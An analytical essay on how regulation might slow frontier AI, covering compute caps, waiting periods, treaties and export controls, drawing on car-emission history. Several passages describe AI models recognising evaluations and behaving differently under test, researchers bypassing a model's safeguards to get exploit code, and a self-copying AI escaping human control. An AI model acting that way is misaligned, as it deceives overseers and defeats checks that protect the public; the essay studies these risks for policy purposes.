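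The standard depended on other rules. Lead in petrol ruins catalytic converters, so in 1974 the EPA required drivers of cars with converters to use unleaded fuel, as *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* describes. The ban on ozone-destroying CFCs also depended on chemical companies developing substitutes.

Emissions per mile from new American cars have fallen by over 99% since the first national standards in 1967, according to Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*. They attribute most of the fall to the standards. They add that limits on new cars don't reduce emissions from old ones, which produce most of the remaining pollution.

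The car patent study found no significant effect from emission rules, but those rules limited pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, so carmakers could comply by cleaning up the petrol engine rather than inventing an electric car. Rozendaal and Vollebergh's *Policy-induced innovation in clean technologies* found that standards for fuel economy and greenhouse gases did consistently increase patenting in zero-emission technology between 2000 and 2016. Taxes also played a role. Gessner's *Environmental Regulation in the Car Industry and Technological Change Among Suppliers* found that in Europe, stricter standards for carmakers also led their suppliers, which the law did not directly regulate, to innovate more in low-emission technology.

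### California's electric cars and Volkswagen's diesels

In 1990 California required that 2% of the new cars the largest carmakers sold there in 1998, and 10% in 2003, produce no exhaust emissions. General Motors built about 1,100 electric EV1s and leased them to drivers. Batteries improved more slowly than the regulators had hoped, and in 1996 the state dropped the requirements for the years before 2003. After carmakers sued, the state rewrote the remaining requirements to give more credit for hybrids and other alternatives. General Motors took back the EV1s and crushed most of them.

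The 1990 rule was harder to meet than the 1970 limits because it needed people to buy a different and much less convenient car, whereas carmakers could meet the 1970 limits by adding a part to a car that people already wanted. Anyone could check compliance with the 1990 rule by looking for an exhaust pipe, but regulators find it hard to tell whether a company can't meet a standard or would rather not, and carmakers had claimed before that they couldn't. The programme still paid for some early work on electric cars, and Tesla later earned valuable income by selling credits under a revised version.

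The emissions limit for diesel cars was clear and the test was precise, so Volkswagen designed its cars to pass the test. Software in about 11 million vehicles detected an official test and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to uncover this in 2014 by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board, and the EPA made the cheating public in 2015. A precise standard does little good if the regulator measures only under conditions that the company can predict.

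Companies can also follow a standard honestly but use their technical advances to improve something it doesn't limit. Aghion and colleagues cite an estimate that the fuel efficiency of American passenger cars rose by only 6.5% between 1980 and 2004, while horsepower rose by 80%. Engineers had greatly improved the engine, but fuel economy rules barely tightened for much of that time, and buyers liked powerful cars.

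### Developing the protection first

Nick Bostrom proposed a more general version of redirection in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that governments may be unable to stop a dangerous technology forever but can influence the order in which technologies arrive. He wanted them to delay dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. In biology, for instance, this meant more research on vaccines and antiviral drugs and as little as possible on biological weapons.

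Sandbrink, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) developed this idea in *Differential Technology Development*. The protective technology may make the risky one safer, defend people against its effects, or replace it. For car pollution, these are the catalytic converter, the indoor air filter and the electric car.

Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in ten years and a defence against it in twelve, leaving people exposed for two years. A government could close the gap by bringing the defence forward two years, or by bringing it forward one year and delaying the danger by one. The proposal can therefore work without a halt or much of a slowdown, but officials must judge in advance which technologies are protective. Some are both protective and dangerous. Research on how a virus spreads, for example, can help both vaccine makers and weapon makers.

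### What would an AI standard have to measure?

Emission limits capped the grams of pollutant a car could emit per mile, which inspectors could measure regardless of how the engine worked, and lower emissions meant less harm. Companies knew the target and could choose the cheapest way to meet it. Existing AI laws have mostly pushed developers towards testing and reporting, without setting such a limit.

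Training compute is the easiest thing to count, but it is closer to an engine's size than to the pollution it emits. A compute cap would reward a company for getting more capability out of each calculation but give it no extra reason to make its models safe.

A closer equivalent would be a limit on how often a system does something dangerous. A law might allow an AI agent to exceed its permissions in no more than one task in 10,000. To be 95% confident that an agent met this limit, a tester would need about 30,000 tasks in a row without a violation. That is feasible with automated tests, but the result would only apply to tasks similar to those tested. Like a limit in grams per mile, this limit also wouldn't cap the total. If violations per task fell tenfold while people gave agents a hundred times as many tasks, total violations would rise tenfold. The number of violations would also be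 a poor guide to the harm, because one might delete a file while another shut down a hospital.

Detection of tests may be a worse problem with AI than it was with Volkswagen's cars. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect a test, but a model may learn to do so without anyone intending it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use much better than chance. Regulators would need to check systems in real use, as the West Virginia researchers did with cars.

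Some narrower standards look more promising. For example, a government could require a model to withstand 1,000 hours of attempts by hired experts to extract instructions for a biological weapon. This would measure an outcome, leave the method to the company, and become stricter as attackers improved. It would provide very little evidence about whether the model might act against its developer's wishes.

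### Can safety work be separated from capability work?

Many AI researchers object that the distinction does not hold in practice. Their usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers like the ones people prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI systems follow human intentions. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method then helped make ChatGPT hugely popular, which increased investment and competition in AI.

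Aghion and colleagues faced a similar problem with patents that make combustion engines more efficient, which they call "grey". These patents reduce pollution per mile but also make petrol cars more attractive, so their total effect is unclear. The results depended somewhat on how the study classified patents. When it counted hybrids as grey, the estimated effect of fuel prices on clean patents fell by a third and was no longer statistically significant, although the gap between clean and grey patents grew slightly.

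A government that paid companies for measured improvements in AI safety could easily pay for capabilities by mistake. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' scores on safety tests with their scores on tests of general ability. Many of the safety scores rose closely with general ability, so a company could improve them by training a larger model. The paper recommends favoring safety tests whose scores don't automatically rise with general ability.

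There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that a brief push would be enough. Clean and dirty energy are substitutes, but safety and capability are probably closer to complements, because customers want both in the same product. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, research on complements flows towards whichever is further behind. By analogy, companies would work on safety without being told to whenever poor safety was holding back sales. They would have less reason to prevent harms to people who aren't their customers, and a temporary subsidy wouldn't permanently change that, so a rule would have to stay in force.

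Protective work outside the AI companies is easier to separate from AI development. Faster vaccine production, better security for hospital computers, and checks on who orders synthetic DNA would all reduce the damage from misuse while doing little to speed up AI. A government could fund them without deciding what counts as AI safety research. They would offer much less protection against an AI system that its developer could no longer control.

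## Which rules could slow frontier AI, and by how much?

People who worry about losing control of AI mostly want to slow the development of the most capable systems, and they have proposed fairly detailed rules to do it. Some rules would limit computing power or the use of AI to build more AI. Others would stop a company from training a model until it showed that the model was safe. The expected delays range from a couple of weeks to however long a treaty lasts.

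### Freezing the size of training runs

Suppose the compute in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year (5 × 3). If a government froze training compute and nothing else changed, better algorithms would still make effective compute grow threefold a year.

These gains multiply from year to year, so it makes sense to compare them on a log scale, where going from 1 to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 100:

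log 3 ÷ log 15 ≈ 0.41

AI would improve at about 41% of its former speed, so progress that used to take a year would take almost two and a half. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the figure would be 53%.

Fivefold growth is on the high side. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, reported that training compute for the largest models doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Multiplying the DeepMind figures for hardware spending and computing per dollar gives 3.75-fold. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites a range from threefold to 60-fold a year.

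| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Speed left after a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 41% |
| 5-fold | 6-fold | 53% |
| 5-fold | 60-fold | 72% |
| 3.3-fold | 3-fold | 48% |
| 3.3-fold | 6-fold | 60% |

Compute growth may also slow without any rule. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to finish and that investors will hesitate to fund them when returns are uncertain. If training compute would only have doubled each year without a freeze, AI would still progress at 61% of its original speed under one.

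The calculation assumes that everyone obeys the cap and that a model's abilities depend only on the effective compute used to train it. The second assumption has become weaker, because companies can now get better answers from a finished model by running it for longer. Running a finished model is called inference. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord argues that the consequences depend on whether companies use the extra inference to serve customers or to train the next model. If they use it for training, a cap that counted only conventional training would miss much of the work.

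Even under a fixed compute cap, AI models could keep improving if algorithms did. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a government would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year to keep the best models at a constant level.

### Experiments need computers too

The most doubtful assumption in the table is that algorithms would keep improving at the old rate. Researchers need a lot of chips to test new algorithms, because many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones.

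Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put this into a standard economic model of research. If A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the compute available for experiments, then

yearly growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

where λ and β are positive numbers. More experiments speed up progress, while past progress slows it down because researchers have already found the easier ideas. Algorithms can keep improving at a steady rate only if the compute for experiments keeps growing.

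For example, suppose β is 1, so that every doubling of efficiency makes the next percentage gain twice as hard. If a government froze compute for both training and experiments, algorithms would improve about 2.1-fold in the first year instead of threefold, and 4.3-fold over three years instead of 27-fold. If effective compute had been growing 15-fold a year, overall progress would fall to about 27% of its previous speed in the first year and 11% in the third. This value of β is only an illustration, but with any positive value, progress would keep slowing as the freeze continued.

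Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew steadily. In the model, halving the growth of research and training compute halves the growth of the time horizon. OpenAI's spending plans implied that compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. Under those plans, AI would handle month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. The delay was seven years for tasks that AI must complete 80% of the time.

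These dates were forecast before the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, so they are probably too late. The relative effect of a slowdown is more useful, though the evidence for it is limited. Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with the same algorithms at different sizes. Time horizon rose with compute roughly as they predicted, with some levelling off at the top. They also assume that computing, rather than labour, holds back research. This assumption excludes the main reason people want a cap, which is the possibility that AI researchers could greatly speed up progress on a fixed number of chips.

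The LessWrong post *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates the effect of a deeper cut, using an AI Futures Project model in which AI gradually takes over the research. A company that loses 90% of its computing for research and training takes about six times as long (80% interval 3.5 to 8) to get from one level of capability to another as a company whose computing stays at its current level. The simple multiplication in the table would give a much smaller slowdown, because it applies each new algorithm's gains to all the computing a company has ever done. In practice, a better algorithm helps only with computing done after its discovery, and the company with the cut can do only a tenth as much of that.

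A cap's effect therefore depends heavily on whether it covers single training runs or all research. Under a limit on single runs, a company could move its spare chips to experiments and find better algorithms faster. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, proposes a hard cap on a company's total research compute, with a tax that rises as the company approaches the cap. Under this proposal, a cap on single runs would be only a backstop against evasion.

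### A waiting period before a model helps build its successors

Amodei wants Congress to limit recursive self-improvement more directly. A company that trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would initially be 60 to 90 days, but an agency could make it much longer. Anthropic may lengthen its own 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Work on safety and security is exempt.

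The delay is largest if every new model is essential for building the next and research on capabilities stops completely during each wait. The total delay is then the number of models times the length of the wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations would take AI beyond human control. With a 14-day wait for each, he gets a total delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days, which he regards as hopelessly inadequate. The proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days would give a total of 360 to 540 days.

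The delay also depends on how often new models appear. Tech Trenches lists release dates of 22 September 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 9 November 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, which are 48 days apart. The table shows the most time each wait could add to a year's worth of progress.

| Time between models | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 days | 106 days | 456 days | 684 days |
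| 3 months | 56 days | 240 days | 360 days |
| 6 months | 28 days | 120 days | 180 days |

The top row is almost certainly too high, because Opus and Fable are separate products and neither release necessarily marked a new generation.

The real delay would be much smaller in every row, because researchers would keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make them 20% faster, they get as much done in 60 days with the old one as in 50 days with the new one, so the wait delays them by 10 days. If the new model would make them twice as fast, the wait delays them by 30 days. The company could also use the time to run tests it would have run anyway, or to prepare experiments for when the wait ends. And if the law covered only "significantly" better models, companies might make their improvements in smaller steps.

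In Lifland's simulation, a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. He assumed that the legal wait would apply to every small improvement, which makes the estimated delays longer. The estimates are very uncertain and depend on how quickly he expects AI to take over research. If that took longer, there would be more models and therefore more waits.

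Amodei's waiting period would probably provide only a few months of the extra year or two he hoped for in September. It would slow progress more if a new model could do research that researchers working with the old model couldn't do at all, which is also when the delay would be most valuable.

### Amodei's other four principles

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, summarises the rest of the plan, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

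Companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier model each time they began to train it or use it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. A rule that applied only from release would not have covered the three unreleased models that Anthropic's staff were using in autumn 2026. The assessments might take days or weeks of work, but much of it would be done while training continued, so by themselves they would barely slow development.

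Government agencies or licensed outside testers would also examine each model. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of a company's tests and risk reports. In November, Amodei went further, saying the government should be able to stop a company from releasing a model, and from training it or using it internally. The delay would depend on how often officials used this power. Lifland supports this power, but he expects constant disputes because nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well.

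Embedded evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees, as bank supervisors do. They wouldn't slow AI development directly, but a waiting period or a limit on research computing is very hard to enforce without someone on site who can see what the computers are doing.

Amodei's last principle, pacing the frontier, would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. This could slow AI more than the waiting period would, or not at all. If the government demanded proof of safety that no existing method could provide, the rule would work as a pause until somebody invented one. The US car emission limits of 1970 were technology forcing in the same way, but regulators gave carmakers more time when they missed their deadlines. AI regulators would face much more pressure to make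 similar concessions to companies that investors expect to transform the economy.

### The AI Futures proposals

Lifland and colleagues suggested four ways for the United States to slow its own AI companies. The simplest is for the government to order a temporary pause, for instance by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.

A milder rule would make AI companies devote at least 70% to customers and at least 25% to safety research whose code and results they must publish. Because of the publication requirement, auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research. A company has little reason to develop valuable new methods under that label if its competitors can read them the same day.

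These minimums would leave 5% for everything else. A company that now uses half its computing for research and training would have to cut that share tenfold. By the LessWrong estimate, it would then advance about six times more slowly than if its research computing had been frozen. However, the 5% would grow with the company's total computing. If that total increased 3.75-fold a year, the 5% would match the amount originally used for research and training within about 21 months. Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure capabilities regularly and tighten the percentages. Without that, the rule would probably have only a temporary effect.

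Instead of setting percentages, a rule could let companies use an AI model in their research only after a waiting period, perhaps nine months from the end of its training. That wait is at least three times as long as Amodei's. A company that trained a new model every three months would do its research with a model about three generations old.

Lifland and colleagues' ideal is a legal limit on risk itself, such as less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company that stayed just below that limit would accumulate a risk of about 11% over a year. Enforcing the limit would require assessors to tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk for an event that has never happened. They acknowledge that these judgements would be subjective, and so more open to abuse by a malicious or incompetent government.

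A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog disputes the project's claim that the US government could impose a slowdown today. No existing law mentions compute allocation or capability caps. That leaves emergency powers, which the Supreme Court read narrowly when it ruled against President Trump's tariffs, or the Defense Production Act, which nobody has used to slow a technology. This is a serious legal problem for rules that set compute percentages or capability caps, but less of an obstacle to short, blunt measures like the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026.

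### A treaty with compute thresholds

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely, have proposed the strictest rule. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), their treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Developers would have to declare runs above 10²² and get approval for them. By common outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 20 times the upper limit, so the treaty would forbid new general-purpose models even at the scale of GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

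People could keep using existing models. Countries would gather their AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new ones and let each other verify compliance.

Barnett, who works at MIRI, explains why the treaty would also have to restrict some research. Suppose a dangerous model now needs 10²⁷ operations to train, a thousand times the treaty's limit. If algorithms improve threefold a year, someone could train it legally after about six years. At tenfold a year, it would take three years, and at 60-fold, less than two. Without restrictions on research, the treaty would only delay such a model, for an unknown length of time.

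If countries joined and obeyed, this proposal would slow frontier AI far more than the others. It would also require the most from them, and whether China would accept such terms is a major open question.

### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Barnett asks whether governments that don't want to restrain AI today would still be able to do so later. He lists 15 developments that would make it harder, and judges four reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse:

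- Algorithms keep improving, until a dangerous model needs too little computing for anyone to monitor.
- Researchers find a much more efficient approach to AI, or get dangerous abilities from existing models by running them for longer.
- A company trains a catastrophically dangerous model.
- The model's weights, the numbers that make it work, become public or somebody steals them.
- An AI system that can copy itself and obtain its own computing spreads beyond human control.

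Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause mass harm directly or do enough AI research to produce a model that could.

In his view, training such a model is a point of no return, even if the company keeps it private. Training might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run the result. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Companies also routinely save many copies during training, and a company that deleted them all could not prove it to a rival country. To enforce restraint, governments would then have to watch for people using the model, which is much harder than watching for people training one.

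Hardware is easier to control for now, because the chips come from a few factories and mostly sit in large data centres. Smuggling, the growth of smaller data centres, and research on training one model across many sites are weakening this advantage. Barnett thinks regaining control of widely scattered chips would be difficult but not impossible. A country that refuses inspections can also accept them later. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

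These ratings are one researcher's judgements, made without measurements, and he works for an organisation that already favours a halt. The argument about algorithms and copied weights is still hard to dispute, because nobody can make people forget a method or prove that no copy of a file remains. Barnett admits that there is no clear sign of when any of these developments has gone too far, and concludes that governments should act early. This is most convincing for measures that impose little burden, such as tracking chips and making companies report what their models can do. A ban on large training runs would sacrifice a great deal if the danger turned out to be small, so it needs stronger evidence than the possibility that it might become impossible later.

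### Would progress jump when a pause ended?

Critics of a pause often argue that companies would catch up afterwards. Suppose a government froze training compute for two years while companies kept buying chips. In the example where compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms add threefold, effective compute would grow 9-fold during the freeze instead of 225-fold. When the freeze ended, companies could start training runs 25 times as large and make up the whole difference at once. Dangerous models would arrive at about the same time as without the freeze, but researchers would have much less time to study the models in between.

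AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that such a jump can happen only if the rule ends suddenly or someone evades it, and if progress can then return most of the way to where it would have been. If the rule let companies keep serving customers, they would probably keep buying chips, so they would have the hardware for a jump. They couldn't make up the missed experiments as quickly, because each round depends on the results of the last. A cap on all research compute would therefore allow a smaller jump than a cap on single training runs.

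*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* concludes that pausing too early and then resuming could do nothing, or even reduce the time available when it matters most. Its author prefers caps that rise gradually. A cap that doubled each year, for example, would leave effective compute growing sixfold a year instead of 15-fold, or 66% of the former speed on a log scale, with no sudden release at the end. The objection to pausing is therefore a good one against a pause of fixed length, such as the six months proposed in 2023, but fairly weak against a limit that changes slowly.

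### Can a law define recursive self-improvement?

Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used AI to write code that filters data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other end, a future system might design and train its successor with no human involvement, and no natural line separates this from what companies already do.

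A law that imposes a waiting period may not need to define self-improvement, because the wait depends on when a model finished training and what the company uses it for. Officials would still have to separate capabilities research from safety work, which is often hard. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic draws this line for itself under the 14-day rule. Companies also update models continually, which makes it unclear when a model has finished training and when it has become a new one.

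The think tank IFP proposes that the government specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe risks, and set a threshold for each. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to shift computing and staff to other work, such as new applications of AI. Such a list would be clearer than a general ban, but it would need frequent updates. Limits on total research compute would avoid most of this problem, because they apply whether people or AI systems do the research. Tax authorities already decide what counts as research when companies claim tax credits for it, often after long arguments. A speed limit on AI could be written, but it would be expensive to enforce because it would produce similar arguments with much more money at stake.

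### Would the rules protect incumbents?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that only companies with "armies of lawyers" could afford to comply with such rules, so the leading companies would write the rules and keep everyone else out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also reports his complaint that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking rules for its own benefit.

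His proposals cover only companies at or near the frontier, so they wouldn't apply to a start-up that makes videos with AI. Companies hoping to reach the frontier have more reason to worry, because audits and embedded evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its budget and could discourage innovation, as the French labour rules seem to do. Le Pogam's objection also applies strongly to the requirement that companies use 70% of their computing to serve customers. A new developer with few customers couldn't comply, though an exemption for companies below a certain size would solve that. The exemption wouldn't help with another problem, which is that a company with 20 times as many chips as its rival would still have 20 times as much computing for research.

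A fixed cap on research compute would have the opposite effect, holding back the largest companies and letting smaller ones catch up. According to Parekh, Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. If Anthropic mainly wanted protection, it would have good reason to ask for a weak national law that overrode stricter state ones. Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer, because a power to block any model that seems too risky leaves a lot of room for favouritism, much more than a simple numerical limit that applies to every large developer.

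## What has government action done to AI development so far?

Governments have banned a chatbot, restricted chip sales, made a company withdraw its newest models, and passed several laws on testing and disclosure. No government has yet imposed a compute cap or a legal waiting period on frontier AI companies. The actions taken so far clearly changed when companies released some systems and who could use them. Their effect on the pace of development is much harder to establish, because researchers rarely have an unaffected group of companies for comparison.

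### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT has the best comparison group of any case here, because programmers in other European countries had access throughout. At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked the service there. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after explaining more about how it used personal data, giving people a way to object, and adding an age check.

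The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used this difference in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They followed the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Italians also began using tools for getting around internet blocks more often, which probably explains some of the recovery.

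The fall by half may not be a reliable finding. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky tracked over 36,000 users and found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Either way, the ban briefly affected use and led OpenAI to change how it handled personal data. It probably didn't affect the pace of development, since OpenAI lost only one national market for a month.

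### American chips and Chinese models

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. ChatGPT appeared less than two months later, and Chinese companies began spending far more on AI. Researchers can therefore learn very little about the controls' effect by comparing China before and after them, and there is no similar country with free access to chips to compare it with.

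The rules have changed several times. Nvidia sold Chinese customers the H800, a chip designed to comply with the limits, until the US government banned that too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules in January 2026, replacing a presumption of refusal for export licences for Nvidia's H200 with case-by-case review. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter ending on 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), and then stopped shipping them without a public explanation. China also limits these imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips, so some of the shortage is its own choice. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter.

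US export controls have very probably reduced the computing power available in China. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* concludes that the limits on chipmaking tools significantly slowed the growth of Chinese chip production. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Chinese chipmakers could not match the computing power of three million Nvidia H200 chips before 2028 or 2029.

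It is less clear that Chinese models are worse as a result. Sceptics usually cite DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models impressed researchers around the world despite being trained on H800s. The H800 could do about as many AI calculations per second as the version Nvidia sold elsewhere, and differed mainly in its slower connections to other chips. DeepSeek's success therefore shows that good engineers can work around slow connections, but not what they could have done with far fewer or far weaker chips.

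*Whack-a-Chip* (2024) studies Tencent, the Chinese games and internet company, using traces in its published code to identify the chips behind its research. It finds both export-controlled chips and strong models trained on weaker, permitted ones. The best example for sceptics of the controls is probably GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* claims that the model relies entirely on Chinese chips and codes about as well as its competitors.

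Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which companies may not export to China. The claim, reported in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, rests on DePue's own research and a social media post. If he is right, enforcement has been poor, but the banned chips also matter a great deal, because companies would hardly go to this trouble if the permitted ones were as good. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) treats gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market as reasons to add other controls, such as limits on access to finished models.

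*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) collected past improvements in algorithms and estimated how many of them could still have been discovered under various limits on computing power. The share was large enough that the paper predicts chip controls will do little to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. The estimate is better evidence of whether researchers could find a method than of how soon they would find it, and researchers with plenty of chips can test more ideas at once.

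*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies, which found no sign that the controls hindered innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. This increase could mean that the controls made the companies stronger, or that the companies were paying to reinvent things they used to buy.

The controls may have changed the direction of Chinese AI. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) links them to models that need less computing and that customers can download, adapt and run on their own machines. This is plausible, but companies everywhere want to save on computing, and companies that are behind often give models away to win users. American developers can also copy the efficient methods that Chinese companies publish, so this change might speed up AI elsewhere.

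### The November 2026 rule on rented computers

Chinese companies have got around the controls partly by renting chips in other countries. In November 2026 the US government extended the controls to this practice. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 Nvidia H100s. Suppliers also need a licence to send most advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

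Before this rule, IFP, the think tank that proposed thresholds for automated AI research, made projections that help to estimate the rule's possible effect. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that IFP expected Chinese companies to have access to the equivalent of one million H100s abroad at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. According to Singh, IFP expected these chips to provide a quarter and then a third of China's total AI computing. These figures imply the following totals, in millions of H100s.

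| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| In China | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| Total | 4.0 | 8.4 |

If the rule ended all of this renting, and computing capacity inside China kept growing at the projected rate of about 1.9-fold a year, Chinese companies would reach 8.4 million H100s around the end of August 2028, eight months late. The delay in capabilities would be shorter because algorithms would keep improving. If they improved threefold a year, companies would make up for the missing computing capacity in about three months. A shortage of chips for experiments would lengthen the delay, while evasion, new licences and extra Chinese production would shorten it.

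The limit also applies to each data centre, or group of linked ones. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres, which would work for serving customers but not for a large training run. The rule should therefore affect the pace of development more than the use of finished models.

Its effects have only begun. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, so they can continue until mid-February 2027, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The Straits Times reports that Tencent's president told investors that losing computing power could make a future model take longer to develop and "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba said it might scale back its data centre plans. Chinese companies have some reason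 to complain because they would like the US to relax the rules, but they also have reason not to alarm their shareholders.

### Texas and its data centres

Texas restricted another physical input in 2026 by pausing approvals for data centres. A large data centre takes a year or more to build, so the pause could not have affected much AI training by December. Its later effect depends on how easily companies can build elsewhere.

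Suppose Texas would have hosted a fifth of new American AI computing during the pause, and companies moved three-quarters of that to other states. The country would lose 5% of the new capacity. If computing grows 3.75-fold a year, as in the DeepMind figures, the country would make up the loss in about two weeks. Only a pause in many states at once, or a national shortage of electricity and equipment, would cause a much longer delay.

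### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company a letter that, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could receive either model. The government relied on general export laws, which had stayed in force when it dropped a separate Biden-era plan to control the weights of advanced models.

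The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested, including weaker and older ones, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is accurate, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers.

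On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the order. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

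The suspension changed the product as well as its release and use. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests, and said the classifier blocked the reported technique over 99% of the time. The company admitted that it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Without a count of the attacks prevented and the useful work lost, nobody can say whether users and the public benefited overall.

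Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and to supply staff and computing for joint research. It described these commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. The company had already doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before the launch, so the later order can't have caused that increase. The new classifier is the clearest change the order produced.

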